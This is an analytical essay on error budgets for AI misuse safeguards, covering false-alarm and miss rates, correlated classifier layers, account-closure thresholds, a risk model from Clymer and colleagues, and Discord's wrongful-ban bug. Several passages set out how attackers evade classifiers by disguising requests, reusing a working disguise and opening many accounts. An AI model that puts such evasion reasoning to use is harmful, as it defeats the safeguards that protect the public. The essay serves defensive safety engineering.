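Better training, a second classifier and verified access all reduce errors, but none eliminates them. An error budget is an amount of error that a developer accepts in advance, divides among the parts of a system and then monitors. Suppose a service handles 10 million harmless exchanges a day, and its developer accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, or 5,000 false alarms a day. The developer might allot 2,500 of these to the cybersecurity classifier, 2,000 to the biology classifier and 500 to everything else. If an update would raise the cybersecurity classifier's false alarms to 3,500 a day, the developer has to improve the update or reduce the other allotments by a total of 1,000.

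### Permitted downtime and permitted failure

The term "error budget" comes from the engineering of large online services. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that a service with a target of 99.99% availability can be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, so a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them. Product managers set the target for each quarter, and a monitoring system measures the result. Developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once failures use it up, releases stop while engineers make the service more reliable.

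O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an account of the same practice, argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost any service. Users cannot tell 100% from 99.999%, because their laptops and internet connections fail far more often. Google tries not to exceed its targets by much, since extra reliability costs money and slows down new features. This reasoning applies well to false alarms. A developer whose classifier uses only half its false-alarm budget could lower the threshold and catch more misuse.

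In functional safety, engineers who design automatic protection systems for places such as refineries budget for the probability that a system fails when it is needed. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels. The probability of failure must be below 1 in 10 at level 1, and the limit is ten times stricter at each higher level, reaching 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) calculates how often a system that closes valves in response to pressure readings would fail. Its sensors have a 0.024% probability of failure on demand, its computer 0.0002% and its valves 0.105%. The total is 0.129%, or one failure in 777 demands. Making the computer ten times more reliable would barely reduce the total, because the valves account for four fifths of it.

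### What an attacker changes

These probabilities describe random faults, such as those from wear. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, contrasts them with systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification or design that make a system fail on particular inputs. An analysis of 34 incidents suggested that most control-system failures began with an inadequate specification, although Brazendale cautions that the sample was small. He also reports that the draft of IEC 61508 noted a danger in "the numbers game" and, for the two strictest levels, required a record of use in comparable systems and environments instead of a theoretical calculation.

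A classifier that misses 1 in 1,000 test attacks may miss every request from someone who has studied it and found a way to disguise harmful requests. A budget for misses therefore has to specify which attackers it covers and how much effort they make, and the developer has to revise it when a new technique appears.

Most misses go unnoticed, so a developer that waited for observed misses to use up the budget might never act. Acting on the miss rate for a regularly updated set of planted attacks would be better.

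Each kind of misuse should have its own limit on misses, as well as its own threshold. Google makes a similar distinction in its example of a contacts app. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the problem while the app runs, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, shutting it down is appropriate.

### Repeated exposure

A rate that looks tiny for one exchange can be large for a regular user. If p is the false-alarm rate and flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n harmless exchanges is

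1 − (1 − p)^n

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a harmless user with 2,000 exchanges a year has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.0026%, roughly a twentieth of the original.

In practice, flags tend to cluster. If they came in clusters of ten, the false-alarm rate would still be 0.05%, but only 9.5% of these users would get any flags in a year, and most of those would get ten.

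The same formula applies to attackers. With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. But the classifier flags the first attempt 99% of the time, and an attacker who keeps trying is flagged an average of 99 times before the first success. How the developer responds to repeated flags therefore matters more than whether the miss rate is 1% or 2%.

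Suppose the developer closes an account after a fixed number of flags in a year. The next table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once before losing the account, and the chance that a harmless user with 2,000 exchanges loses theirs.

| Flags before closure | Attacker succeeds first | Harmless user loses account, independent flags | Harmless user loses account, clusters of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
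| 1 | 1.0% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.37% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | under 0.0001% | 9.5% |

If flags are independent, a limit of five works well. If they come in clusters of ten, raising the limit from one to ten helps attackers without protecting harmless users. The developer could instead count separate occasions, so that ten flags in one afternoon's conversation count once, or have a person check the flags before closing an account.

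An attacker can also open more accounts. With a limit of five flags, 20 accounts allow at least 100 attempts, which brings the chance of success back to 63% or more. Closing accounts therefore works much better when new ones are hard to get.

Real attempts aren't independent either. A hundred of them may use only a few different ideas, but a disguise that works once may keep working until the developer finds it.

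### Layers that fail together

Suppose an attack has to get past two layers of protection, such as the model's trained refusals and a classifier, and each layer misses 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the combined miss rate is still 5%.

Safety engineers use a "beta factor", written β, for the share of failures with a common cause. If each layer has a miss rate of m, the combined miss rate of two layers is approximately

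βm + [(1 − β)m]²

The table applies this to layers that each miss 5%, and shows what a third layer of the same kind would add.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers miss | Three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Even when only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the third layer adds little. The valves in the 61508 Association's example show the same effect. By its formulas, one valve would fail on about 0.95% of demands, and a pair that failed independently would fail on about 0.012%. The example assumes that 10% of failures have a common cause (β = 10%), which raises the figure for the pair to 0.105%, about nine tenths of it from common causes.

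The draft standard that Brazendale describes lets engineers add the levels of parallel systems only under strict conditions. Each level is a factor of ten, so adding levels means multiplying failure probabilities. Among other things, the systems must use different technologies, share no parts or services whose failure could disable both, and generally measure different things. Even a text classifier and a probe might not qualify, because they may share training data and the software that connects them.

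Two layers can also miss fewer attacks together than they would if their errors were independent. If a request is encoded to get past the model's trained refusals, the encoding itself may trigger the classifier. Developers should therefore send the same attacks through both layers and count how many get past both, instead of multiplying two separate miss rates. By the rule of three, it takes about 1,200 attacks with no joint miss to show that the combined miss rate is below 0.25%.

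Imperfect tests also weaken the result. In a version of the valve example with larger allowances for common causes, the system fails on 1 in 717 demands if annual tests reveal every hidden fault. When the 61508 Association assumes that the tests reveal only 85% of valve faults and 90% of sensor faults, the failure rate rises to 1 in 295. Tests that use planted attacks also miss some faults.

### From a miss rate to total risk

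A miss rate alone does not show how much harm will result. A safety case is meant to connect the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It describes two kinds for misuse, one arguing that the model lacks the ability to help with serious harm and the other that safeguards keep a capable model's risk tolerably low.

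The example by Clymer and colleagues is of the second kind. Its main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold, which the developer might express as expected deaths per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices cause harm in one specified way. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.
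- With the safeguards in place, this risk stays below the threshold. The developer has to show that its tests overstate the risk if anything, and that it can correct a problem within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is available.

The second claim rests on a mathematical model of total risk:

risk = serious attempts per year × expected damage per success × average chance of success

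The chance of success grows with the time a person puts in, and the average accounts for how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce risk by making each useful answer take longer to get. The developer estimates this delay by timing red-teamers and adding the time a separate team needs to get around a ban. It doesn't close the red-teamers' own accounts because that would slow the search for weaknesses.

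An invented example shows how a miss rate enters the calculation. Suppose a novice's project requires 20 forbidden answers and would take 100 working days with an unguarded assistant. The classifier misses 1% of attempts, and the developer closes accounts after five flags, so each answer takes about 100 attempts and 20 accounts. If an attempt takes six minutes and opening an account takes an hour and a half, each answer takes about 40 hours, or five working days. The 20 answers therefore add 100 days, and the project takes 200. If 20 people a year would persist for 100 days but only 4 for 200, the safeguards cut the number who reach the end of the project from 20 a year to 4.

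That result holds only if each answer needs a fresh search. If the first success reveals a disguise that works every time, the other 19 answers take almost no extra time. The project then takes about 105 days, and nearly all 20 people would persist that long. Quick repairs therefore matter as much as the miss rate. The hypothetical developer pays people who report such disguises and retrains the safeguards every 24 hours.

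Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden failure of all safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to rise above the threshold, so a month was enough time to respond. They acknowledge that the month is arbitrary, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

The model assumes that no novice succeeds in under two weeks, that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues concede that some assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. The last assumption seems especially doubtful, because an assistant that made such projects look feasible might lead more people to try. The restriction to novices is another weakness, since Anthropic's biology safeguards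 for Fable 5 were partly a response to well-resourced groups.

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and consider it better than no model. The model helps with budgeting even if nobody trusts its final number, because it shows which quantities matter most. In the invented example, whether a disguise can be reused matters far more than whether the classifier misses 1% or 0.5% of attempts.

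### Recovery from false alarms

The burden of a false alarm depends partly on how long it takes to correct. O'Reilly describes reliability as a function of the time between failures and the time needed to repair them. A developer can likewise reduce the burden on users by correcting false alarms faster, even if the classifier raises just as many.

In 2026, a bug disrupted how the messaging platform Discord corrects errors in its image scanning. Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material and expects some false matches. According to the statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), the system should pause an account's uploads until an employee has reviewed the image. The bug caused it to ban the account instead. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records that the bug also kept accounts banned after review had cleared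 them.

Discord counted about 8,200 wrongly banned accounts from May, plus 200 more over a weekend in early July. Washenko (2026) also reported around 8,200 in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*. In an apology reproduced in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, linked the 200 to grid-like images. Users had reported bans for pictures of chessboards and Minecraft inventories. The other bans involved different harmless images. Discord says it has restored every account, but Windows Central reports that a community note on the company's post disputes this.

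Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected about 1 in 24,000 of them over roughly two months. A budget for the share of users banned might not have revealed it. The image matching may have stayed as accurate as before, because the bug changed what happened after a match. The number of bans without a completed review should have been zero, so a limit on that number would have exposed the problem almost immediately.

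If the 8,200 bans were spread evenly over eight weeks and all lasted until the end, users lost about 230,000 days of access. If Discord had corrected each ban within a day, they would have lost at most 8,200 days.

Appeals help only the users who file them. Suppose a service wrongly bans 1,000 users, 40% of them appeal, and reviewers restore 90% of those accounts. The reviewers restore 360 accounts, and 640 users stay banned. If the same reviewers checked every ban without waiting for an appeal, they would restore 900.

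Graded consequences allow more time to find mistakes. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead first to a temporary suspension, then a warning and then a ban, and a person reviews the record before the developer reports anyone to the authorities. Consequences should depend on the severity of the suspected misuse as well as the number of flags. Platformer's *Inside Discord's reform movement for banned users* describes how Discord examined its own rules on warnings and suspensions. A three-strikes rule punished minor and major violations alike, and it did nothing to reform users who didn't deserve a permanent ban.

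A consequence that the developer can't undo, such as OpenAI's block on an individual identifier, requires review beforehand and a much smaller error budget.

### Is any miss rate acceptable?

Some people reject a budget for misses when one miss could contribute to thousands of deaths. In a passage about a former nuclear safety consultant, Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* says the risks of nuclear power dictate "zero tolerance for failure". Even O'Reilly's account of error budgets exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from its argument against 100% targets.

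Supporters of zero tolerance can argue that developers would treat an error budget as permission to miss misuse. Google's engineers are expected to use up their error budgets, but no developer should be content with missing three requests for a biological weapon because it had allowed for five. Supporters can also argue that nobody can verify a low enough miss rate against attackers who adapt, so publishing a rate would give false reassurance. On this view, a developer that cannot rule out a catastrophic miss should withhold the dangerous ability.

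Their opponents can reply that every useful classifier has a miss rate above zero, because the only way to guarantee no misses is to flag everything. A developer that releases a capable model has therefore accepted some miss rate, and if it doesn't state the rate, outsiders can't challenge it. The nuclear industry also plans for failure, with backup systems and a final physical barrier against the release of radiation. If nobody has agreed in advance which misses are tolerable, a single miss can lead to a dispute, as seems to have happened with Fable 5, which the US government restricted after one bypass that Anthropic considered minor.

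The best argument for zero tolerance is that the developer doesn't have to release the model. This is a strong argument, and a developer should withhold an ability if it can't make a credible case that the added risk is below its limit. But some people would attempt the same harm without the model, so withholding it doesn't reduce the total risk to zero. The developer still has to decide how much added risk is too much, which requires a number or something close to one.

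The case for stating a limit is therefore stronger, provided the developer also describes the attacks it tested and how uncertain the estimate is. Zero tolerance is still the right response to known misses. If a disguised request gets past the safeguards against biological weapons, the developer should fix the weakness at once, however much of the error budget remains.

It is less clear who should set the limit. Brazendale explains that the draft standard did not specify an acceptable level of safety because that was a legal question. Most of the people a biological weapon could kill are not the developer's customers and have no say in its error budget, which is a good reason not to let the developer decide alone.
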